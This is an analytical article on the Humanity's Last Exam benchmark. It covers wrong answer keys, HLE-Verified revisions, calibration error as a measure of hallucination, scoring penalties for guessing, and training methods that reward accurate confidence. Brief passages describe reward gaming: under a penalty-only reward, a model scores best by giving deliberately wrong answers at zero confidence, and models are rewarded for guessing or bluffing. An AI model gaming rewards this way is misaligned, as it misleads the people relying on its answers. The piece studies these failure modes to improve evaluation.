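When every model scored below 10%, wrong answer keys could add only a point or two to the measured overconfidence, because the models gave few correct answers that could be marked wrong. Wrong keys therefore can't explain o1's calibration error at launch. The effect grows with accuracy. The highest recorded accuracy on Scale's leaderboard in November 2026 was 54.8%. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong, that model's true accuracy would be about 65%, and wrong keys would account for about 10 points of its apparent overconfidence.

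At the same rate of wrong answer keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score 84.6%. If it stated 100% confidence every time, its calibration error would be 15.4%. A score well above 84.6% would be a warning sign, because the model would have to reproduce some of the wrong keys, perhaps after seeing them in training.

Wrong keys also mean that a model can lower its calibration error by understating its confidence. HLE prompts models for their confidence in their answers, but the calibration error compares that confidence with how often the answers match the key. To get a perfect score, the model in the first example would have to state about 80% confidence in answers that were 95% likely to be right.

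### HLE-Verified

Researchers at Alibaba, including some from its Qwen model team, tested the effect directly in *HLE-Verified* (February 2026). Outside experts first judged the question, answer and explanation for each of the 2,500 items. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared the results with the key. In-house experts then reviewed this evidence and passed a question only if they found both its wording and its answer sound. They left 668 questions, or 27% of the exam, unchanged.

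For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections that preserved what the question was meant to test. In-house experts chose among these and model-generated corrections, and approved 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, for example because experts still disagreed or the answer depended on an unusual assumption.

One of the revisions shows how hard it can be to tell whether an answer key is wrong. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to say how often the draft would be accepted if the same model played both roles. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, the value the theory implies. An engineer who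 had watched the system run might well defend the original answer. A model that gave the theoretical answer with 99% confidence would have counted as confidently wrong before the revision and right after it.

Other cases are less debatable. A medical question described complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The reviewers corrected this to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

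Many revisions changed only the explanation, which plays no part in grading, so the counts don't mean that 73% of the keys were wrong. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions could affect a grade. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer the researchers had changed, and by about 8 to 12 points on all the text-only questions. For five of the seven models in the results, the overall rise is 26% of the rise on the changed questions, which implies that the researchers changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions. This is more than the makers' 15.4%, although some of the changes only repaired notation.

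The results for the seven models were:

| Model | Accuracy, original → revised exam | Calibration error, original → revised exam | Calibration error on changed questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56% → 49% | 74% → 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40% → 32% | 59% → 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45% → 36% | 63% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 55% → 46% | 70% → 39% |
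| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% → 38% | 66% → 57% | 79% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56% → 46% | 70% → 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% → 29% | 73% → 63% | 83% → 47% |

For every model, calibration error on the whole text-only exam fell by 7 to 10 points, about as much as accuracy rose. The models' average confidence hardly changed, so the improvement came from the grading and not from the models judging their own answers better.

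The flaws also affected all seven models by similar amounts, so they had little effect on how the models compared. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error both before and after the revision, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest. Gemini 3 Pro's error stayed at about 95% of what it would have been if the model had always stated 100% confidence.

All seven models were still badly calibrated on the revised exam, with calibration errors of 32% or more. Some of the 689 uncertain questions may also have wrong answer keys, so the true errors could be lower. But the corrections so far have removed less than a quarter of any model's calibration error.

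The revised scores may also make models look slightly better than they are. Models helped find and repair the flawed questions, which could have moved some keys towards the answers that models tend to give. The reviewers reduced this risk by treating the models' answers as supporting evidence and leaving the decisions to human experts. But they could send a question back for another check when several strong models disagreed with its key, so a wrong key that matched the models' usual mistake would have been less likely to be rechecked.

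On the changed questions, Grok 4.1 Fast's accuracy rose from 8% to 43%, well above its 29% on the whole revised exam. The new keys may have favoured the models. But the original filter would also produce this pattern, because an easy question could get into the exam if its key was wrong. A comparison using keys that experts had corrected without help from models would distinguish the two explanations.

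Wrong answer keys also occur outside the subjects that FutureHouse checked. Among the questions that did not pass the first stage, reviewers judged the answer invalid for 37% in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. Because mathematics is the exam's largest subject, its wrong keys have a large effect on the overall score.

*HLE-Verified* also reports that the models' average confidence on questions with faulty wording rose by about 2 to 11 points after the wording was repaired, depending on the model. The paper suggests that low confidence could help identify flawed questions. This might work if a question is ambiguous or lacks a condition, but it can't reveal a wrong key directly, because the model never sees the key. A better sign of a wrong key would be several models giving the same "wrong" answer with high confidence.

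### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

HLE-Rolling is the exam makers' own corrected version. Scale Labs describes the release of 17 September 2026 as the result of a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The makers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back. They want researchers to be able to switch to this version once models approach the original exam's "noise ceiling", where errors in the questions and answer keys stop scores from rising further.

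These changes push the calibration error in opposite directions. Correct keys raise accuracy and so lower the error of an overconfident model. Harder questions reduce accuracy and raise the error, unless the model lowers its confidence to match. If the makers identified the easy questions by checking which ones current models solved, they also repeated the original filter with newer models. A change in a model's error between the two versions would not show which of these effects was responsible. To separate them, an evaluator could score the questions that appear in both versions with the old keys and again with the new ones. Scale Labs' leaderboard does not list a separate accuracy or calibration error for HLE-Rolling.

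HLE-Diamond has a different mix of questions from the original exam. Half of its 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. About 27% include images, compared with about 14% in the original. Artificial Analysis now labels the original exam "Legacy" and uses HLE-Diamond in its index of model intelligence.

Artificial Analysis does not report confidence on the new set. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets one attempt at each question, without tools, and a language model checks whether the answer matches the key. The score is the share of correct answers. An evaluator could add the confidence prompt with little extra work, but the resulting calibration errors would not be comparable with the original ones, because both the mix of questions and the answer keys have changed.

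## What calibration error says about hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) gives an example. Adam Tauman Kalai and his three co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The paper also counts reasoning errors as hallucinations, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", so a wrong answer to one of HLE's mathematics questions can be one too.

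### The makers' claim

In the 2025 preprint, Phan and colleagues called high calibration error "indicative of confabulation/hallucination" and repeated the point in the caption to their table of scores. Scale Labs makes a stronger claim on its leaderboard page, describing calibration errors above 80%, paired with accuracy below 10%, as "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination" in all the models measured at first publication. That sentence was still on the page in late November 2026.

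In the matching passages, the *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, doesn't mention hallucination. The caption refers only to low accuracy and high calibration error. The paper still states that models "frequently provide incorrect answers with high confidence", which is narrower than a claim about hallucination and closer to what HLE records.

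### Two counterexamples

Kalai and colleagues accept that calibration error may be loosely indicative of hallucination, but they argue that it isn't a proper measure of it. It only tests how well a model estimates its chance of being right after it has answered. They imagine two models:

- One is always wrong and states 0% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero, but it hallucinates on every question.
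- The other is always right and also states 0% every time. Its calibration error is 100%, but it never hallucinates.

The always-right model is a good counterexample under any definition of hallucination, because it makes no false statements. o3 partly resembled it on GSM8K, where it was almost always right but sometimes stated very low confidence.

Whether the always-wrong model hallucinates is more debatable. If it writes "4 tendons" and then "Confidence: 0%", it has hardly presented the answer as fact. Kalai and colleagues first describe hallucinations as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", which would exclude this case, but later define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which includes it. HLE's prompt also gives the model no way to decline, so 0% is the closest it can come to "I don't know" without breaking the format.

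They reply that it may often be better to withhold such an answer, particularly from users who ignore low-confidence warnings. This is a fair point about products. The HLE prompt requires a confidence percentage, but a chatbot in ordinary use seldom gives one, so a user who sees only "4 tendons" gets a false answer with no sign of doubt.

So either calibration error or hallucination can be high while the other is low. A low calibration error is especially poor evidence that a model rarely makes false statements. The agents that Zhang, Xiong and Wu recalibrated had a calibration error of about 3% on HLE questions but got roughly nine in ten of them wrong.

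### What the HLE data can still support

The counterexamples weaken the claim about the launch models less, because Scale Labs' version of that claim is based on low accuracy as well as high calibration error. A model that is right less than 10% of the time can't resemble the always-right model.

The two numbers together also put a floor under the model's confidence. In each bin, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than their sum, since both lie between 0 and 1. Averaging over the bins gives

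average confidence ≥ (calibration error)² − accuracy

with everything written as a fraction. At an error of 80% and an accuracy of 10%, the floor is 0.64 − 0.10, or 54%. Any model that fits Scale Labs' description therefore stated more than 50% confidence on average while getting at least nine in ten questions wrong.

Most were probably far above that floor. Han and colleagues found that o1's average confidence was 93%. To average that much, o1 must have stated more than 50% confidence on at least 86% of its answers, even if it stated 100% on all of those and exactly 50% on the rest. Only 8% of its answers were right, so at least 78% were wrong but rated more likely right than not.

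Some of the answers marked wrong might be refusals recorded at 100% confidence, and a few might be correct answers marked against a wrong key. But unless a very large number were refusals, o1 hallucinated, in the ordinary sense of the word, on most of the exam.

The same inference is much weaker for the leading models of late 2026. The top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard has 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. A model with that accuracy would get that error if it stated 94% confidence in every answer, or if it stated 16% in every answer. Either way, it would give about 1,130 wrong answers, but it would present them as nearly certain in the first case and as probably wrong in the second. The first case is the better guess because earlier models were overconfident, but accuracy and calibration error alone aren't enough to confirm it.

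Evaluators could measure hallucination more directly by reporting the share of all answers that were wrong and given with high confidence, say at least 90%. That share would fall if a model became more accurate or assigned lower confidence to its wrong answers. Unlike calibration error, it wouldn't penalise underconfidence in correct answers.

It would still cover only the final answers, not the explanations, where a model might cite a nonexistent theorem and yet reach the right number. Kalai and colleagues' framework counts a longer response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they think it would be natural to count degrees of hallucination in such responses.

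### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues' paper is mainly about why hallucinations persist, and its objection to HLE takes up only a few lines at the end of the appendix.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some hallucinations to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the resulting model is expected to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions.

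Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and declining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right.

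About 600 of HLE's questions are multiple choice. A model that guessed at random on all of them would get up to 120 right, adding almost 5 percentage points to its accuracy on the whole exam, while declining them all would add nothing. By comparison, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the entire exam when HLE launched.

HLE's calibration error changes the incentives a little. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the answer to each of a group of questions:

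| Response | Expected points per question | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses and states 10% | 0.1 | 0 points |
| Guesses and states 100% | 0.1 | 90 points |
| Declines and states 0% | 0 | 0 points |
| Declines without a percentage | 0 | 100 points |

A developer who cared about both accuracy and calibration error would want the model to guess and admit that it was guessing. That is better than bluffing, but no combination of the two scores makes declining to answer the best choice. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, so a developer who cared only about rank would have no reason to prefer the first row to the second.

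Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including HLE, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, which uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even its rubric may score an admission of ignorance (3 or 4) below a fair answer that contains hallucinations (5 or 6).

### A penalty stated in the question

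"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalizing wrong answers in the benchmarks that developers already use, and stating the penalty in each question. It argues that even a good separate hallucination test would have little influence while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

The added instruction would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is then

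p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and at 90% it is 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Several human exams have used similar rules, among them India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Stating the threshold matters because how often a model should answer depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that often abstains may score higher under some penalties and lower under others than one that rarely does. If the question states the threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for it by raising the threshold and seeing whether the model's errors fall, without asking for a confidence percentage.

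HLE's existing data would allow a rough preview. An evaluator could treat every answer at or below the threshold as "I don't know" and apply the penalty to the rest. For the four hypothetical models from the first section, with 20 right answers each out of 100, the scores would be:

| Model | Score by accuracy | Threshold 50%, penalty 1 | Threshold 75%, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (90% always) | 20 | −60 | −220 |
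| B (20% always) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| C (80% or 5%) | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| D (95% or 85%) | 20 | −60 | −220 |

The four models are equally accurate. With the penalty, C scores highest because it is the only model whose confidence percentages identify answers worth giving, while A and D score far below a model that never answers. A model told about the penalty might behave differently, so this calculation would not be a substitute for running the test.

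### A test that credits abstention

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test along these lines, built by Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. The prompt instructs the model to make clear when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

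With c, p, i and a for the numbers of responses in those four groups, the hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), where c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct answers, partially correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. It gives a wrong answer the same weight as a right one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. But the prompt doesn't state that threshold, so a model with 40% confidence has no explicit rule for whether that counts as knowing the answer.

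The grading rules also bear on the argument about the always-wrong model. One example response in the grader's instructions contains an admission of not knowing who devised a famous thought experiment, followed by two philosophers as possibilities. The correct grade is "not attempted", even though one of the two is right. On this test, a wrong answer therefore counts as a hallucination unless the model clearly marks it as a guess.

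The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. In October 2026 the company released a second version, which has 3,000 questions and drops the ones that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the current results. The table shows three models from the launch and two from 1 November 2026. Some figures are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or more: the shares of incorrect and other responses, the correct share for Gemini 4 Carbon, the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1, and the index for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

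| Model | Version | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

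Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index because it gave far fewer wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its accuracy can't have been much above 48%, or its index would have been among the top three. A year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of about 70%, although only about a quarter of all its answers were false. The rate can rise even as a model becomes more useful overall. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was uncertain.

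A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its index of zero would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, but even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

HLE's standard run can't produce a comparable figure. If a model answers every question, as the prompt asks, all of its failures are wrong answers, and the formula gives 100% whether the model got 3% or 97% of the questions right. AA-Omniscience, by contrast, records whether a model chose to answer but not how confident it was, so a wrong answer given at 51% confidence counts the same as one given at 99%.

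## Confidence on other tests and methods that make it more accurate

Language models are overconfident on many tests besides HLE, though usually by much less. Their overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and on easy questions they can be underconfident. Researchers can bring confidence much closer to accuracy, either by adjusting a model's stated percentages afterwards or by rewarding accurate confidence during training. They have had more trouble finding a signal that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

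### Overconfidence and difficulty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions, including true-or-false trivia, SAT reading passages and logic problems from the American law school entrance exam. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which left less room to pick out striking results afterward. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

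That 9-point gap is an average of quite different results. On science trivia and SAT reading, where they did well, all but the smallest models were underconfident. On the law school problems, where they got 59% right, they tended to be overconfident. Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

To study difficulty on its own, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American actuarial tables give the real chance that any guess is that close, so there is no answer key to dispute. With a margin of 1 year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average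 confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%.

Confidence moved in the right direction, but only a little over half as far as it should have. Michael and colleagues think this is because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. It responds weakly to difficulty, so it stays too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

The hard-easy effect can explain why models are overconfident on a test as hard as HLE, but probably not why they are so overconfident. A straight line through the two LifeEval averages would put confidence at about 33% for a model that is right 8% of the time. On HLE, o1 was right 8% of the time and stated 93% confidence.

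One difference is that a LifeEval question specifies the margin, which makes its difficulty clear. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the 11 models on LifeEval, at 0.025, or 2.5 points. Its average confidence was 53%, and the average real chance of being correct was 54%. On HLE its calibration error was 72%, and its average confidence was probably around 90%. The model can evidently state moderate confidence when the question makes the uncertainty obvious.

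### Forecasting questions

HLE's makers chose questions that models had failed, and some of its listed answers are wrong. Neither problem should matter much on KalshiBench, described in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025). Nel built it from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on real events, and drew 300 yes-or-no questions at random on subjects such as sports, politics and entertainment. All of them closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training-data cutoff of the five models tested, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

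The models got 64–69% right, slightly more than the 60% they would have got by always answering "no". When they stated more than 90% confidence, they were wrong 27% of the time. This error rate ranged from 15% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 32% for Qwen3-235B. The prompt included an instruction to be calibrated and an explanation of what that meant.

The calibration errors in the same paper are less reliable. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", even if the model had just answered "no". A model that was 90% sure of "no" should therefore have written 10%. Most of the models don't seem to have read it that way:

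| Model | Answers of "no" | Percentages below 50% | Reported ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 15 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16 points |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one percentage below 50%. It was almost certainly reporting its confidence in its own answer, but the scoring treated "no, 95%" as a 95% forecast of "yes". Claude Opus 4.5 had by far the lowest reported error and was the only model whose percentages largely fit the instructions.

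The last column avoids most of this. Nel's averages appear to count a 5% forecast of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no", and the 27% figure seems to use the same conversion. All five models still show overconfidence, by 5 to 16 points. But with 300 questions, accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points, so Claude Opus 4.5's gap could be due to chance.

### A private test scored by Brier score

Confidence Bench, the private multiple-choice test on which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's percentages were informative, grades models by Brier score, where lower is better. Besides the unknowable questions, it has 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, calculations in which a small slip gives a plausible wrong answer, and the exact wording of well-known books. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score about 0.19.

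ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each of the 15 models three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367, even though it got 55% of the questions right.

Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four Confidence Bench categories, but it had a calibration error of 46% on HLE. This is roughly what one would expect from the hard-easy effect, since the model got 76% of the questions right on Confidence Bench and 34% on HLE. The prompts also differed. The Confidence Bench prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess and 50 a coin flip, while the HLE prompt gives only the ends of the scale.

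Confidence Bench replaces a refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, whereas HLE's judge records a missing confidence score as 100%. This difference can matter a good deal, because GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions. Most refusals were on the book questions, where models often declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

### Whether more reasoning helps

On LifeEval, five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. Their guesses were hardly better (a 54% average chance of being right, against 53%), so the improvement came from their stated confidence. The chat group included some old and small models, such as Claude Haiku 3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 also had a lower ECE than its chat model V3 (0.031 against 0.124). The prompt asked all 11 models to work step by step, so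 the difference wasn't simply that only one group reasoned aloud.

Nel concluded the opposite, that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 had the highest calibration error on KalshiBench. But the confusion over "yes" and "no" affects that figure most. By average confidence minus accuracy, GPT-5.2 was no worse than Qwen3-235B. Comparing models from different companies also can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

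ffrench-Constant and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, running the same GPT-5 model at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Scores varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs, so the score probably improved modestly from low to standard effort, with no sign of further improvement at high effort.

On balance, this evidence suggests that some reasoning makes a model's confidence a little more accurate, at least on questions the model has a fair chance of answering. None of the three studies is good evidence that reasoning makes it less accurate. An experiment described below suggests that the way developers train a model to reason may have a different effect.

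### Agents that search the web

BrowseComp is an OpenAI test of facts that are hard to find online but easy to check once found. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it to two agents with a search tool, one using gpt-oss-120b and the other DeepSeek-V3.1, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each final answer.

Both models were badly overconfident. At a stated confidence of 90–94%, the better of the two was right only 53% of the time. But stated confidence still helped predict which answers were right. Accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence, and above 95% it was more than double the overall average, which was about 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

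This looks quite different from the nearly flat curve Han and colleagues drew for o3 on HLE. A likely reason is that an agent on BrowseComp can often check its success by whether it found a page that fits all the clues, whereas a model answering an HLE question from memory rarely has such a check.

Ou and colleagues then used the percentages to decide when an agent should try again. If an agent's confidence was below a threshold, it started over, up to ten times, with instructions to avoid its earlier answers. They set the threshold by looking at how accuracy varied with confidence on separate practice questions, so the method did not require the agents' inflated percentages to be accurate.

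| Model | One attempt | Majority vote of 10 attempts | Retry until confident | Average attempts when retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.8% | 47.5% | 54.5% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.5% | 36.7% | 41.8% | 5.7 |

On a Chinese version of the test, retrying again beat the vote for gpt-oss-120b, but for DeepSeek-V3.1 the vote won, by 59.9% to 54.3%.

Web access doesn't always make a model more accurate, either. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon et al., 2025), which introduced the Chinese version of BrowseComp, reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered 23.2% of the questions correctly from memory but only 7.6% with web search. A calibration error measured without tools is therefore a poor guide to the same model's behaviour with them.

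### Estimating confidence from an agent's whole run

Zhang and colleagues recalibrated their HLE agents with Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which nearly eliminated the calibration error but barely improved AUROC.

HTC calculates confidence from the probabilities that the agent's language model assigns to each fragment of text it produces, rather than from the percentage that the agent writes. It condenses these probabilities into 48 numbers. Some describe how the probabilities change from step to step or fluctuate within a step, and others describe the first and last steps or the length of the run. HTC multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a chance of success. The researchers fit the weights to runs that a judge has already graded. On HLE, the version with the lowest error used about eight of the 48 numbers.

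*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), which uses HTC as a point of comparison, also describes a simpler method that makes the effect of such fitting easier to see. It averages the text probabilities over the run to get one number, z, and then computes

confidence = σ(az + b)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a and b come from the graded runs. Changing b raises or lowers every confidence together. As long as a is positive, a run with a higher z always gets a higher confidence, so no choice of a and b can change the order of the answers, and AUROC stays where it was. But if the agent is right 10% of the time, fitting will pull its confidence down towards 10% and the calibration error will collapse, even if z is worthless.

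HTC can also change how the answers rank by confidence, because it combines several numbers. On HLE this raised AUROC by only 0.03, and HTC's own AUROC varied by about 0.02 between repetitions.

Temperature scaling, a common correction with a single adjustable number, did much worse on calibration. It only reduced ECE from 0.686 to 0.436 when applied to the average text probability in the agent's final step. The method can move confidence towards 50% but not past it, so if an agent is right about 10% of the time, any confidence that starts above 50% will remain at least 40 points too high.

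Zhang and colleagues also fitted HTC on one test and used it on another, with these results:

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | HLE | 0.031 | 0.644 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.645 |
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 0.059 | 0.749 |
| HLE | MMLU-Pro | 0.690 | 0.696 |

The agents were right far more often on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, than on HLE. The version fitted on MMLU-Pro ranked HLE answers just as well as the version fitted on HLE, but its calibration error was 16 times as large. So almost all of the improvement on HLE came from learning how often the agents fail there. In practice, nobody knows in advance how often the agents will fail on the questions users ask.

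Fitting on a mixture of tests may improve calibration. When the researchers fitted on seven tests combined, including HLE, and applied the result to GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, ECE was 0.118, which was better than the 0.142 they got by fitting on GAIA itself. However, AUROC was worse, at 0.647 compared with 0.686.

The AUROCs on HLE may understate how well these signals work. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a sample. If it misgraded 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and marked 10% of the HLE answers as right, nearly half of those marked right would really be wrong. Such errors would pull AUROC much closer to 0.5.

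### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state more accurate confidence percentages, rather than adjusting them afterwards. They usually use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knew, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

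Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from that reward. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. Then

reward = z − (c − z)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

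Stated confidence, c, appears only in the last term, (c − p)², which is zero when c equals p and reduces the reward otherwise. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right, p. That average is then p², which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right:

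| Response | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, states 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Best answer, states 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for correctness alone does not penalize bluffing. If training uses only the penalty, the model scores best by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it, which Damani and colleagues warn about in earlier training methods. Combining the reward and the penalty fixes both problems, but it would not if the penalty were logarithmic, another common way to score probabilities. The honest 60% answer would then earn about −0.07, less than the deliberately wrong one.

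*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects this reward to tests that let a model abstain. Imagine a system that passes on a model's answer only if its confidence is at least t, and scores 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for silence. Apart from a constant factor, these are the points that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Adding up the scores over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives

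∫₀ᶜ (z − t) dt = cz − c²/2

Doubling this gives 2cz − c², which equals the training reward above because z is always 0 or 1. A model that maximises the reward therefore does as well as it can across all the thresholds a user might set.

Damani and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions require facts from two different paragraphs, and the researchers had deleted one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other tests, including SimpleQA and GSM8K.

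| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests | AUROC on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.37. On the other tests it got 46% wrong and had an ECE of 0.46. A model that stated 100% confidence every time would have an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers, and the AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with that. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error on HLE is similarly close to its share of wrong answers. The experiment shows that ordinary reward training can produce this behaviour, but not that it did so in Google's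 models.

Unlike HTC on HLE, the Brier penalty improved discrimination as well as calibration, and it barely reduced accuracy. The trained model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a percentage, which helped less than the reward did. Asking the ordinary model for the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE on the other tests only from 0.46 to 0.39, while the trained model had an ECE of 0.26 without the analysis.

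These results may not carry over to HLE. When a paragraph is missing from a HotpotQA question, the model can detect that it lacks information. HLE questions have no such gap in the text, so a model that misunderstands a piece of mathematics may not detect that it lacks anything. Even on the six other tests, all easier than HLE, confidence was off by 21 points on average.

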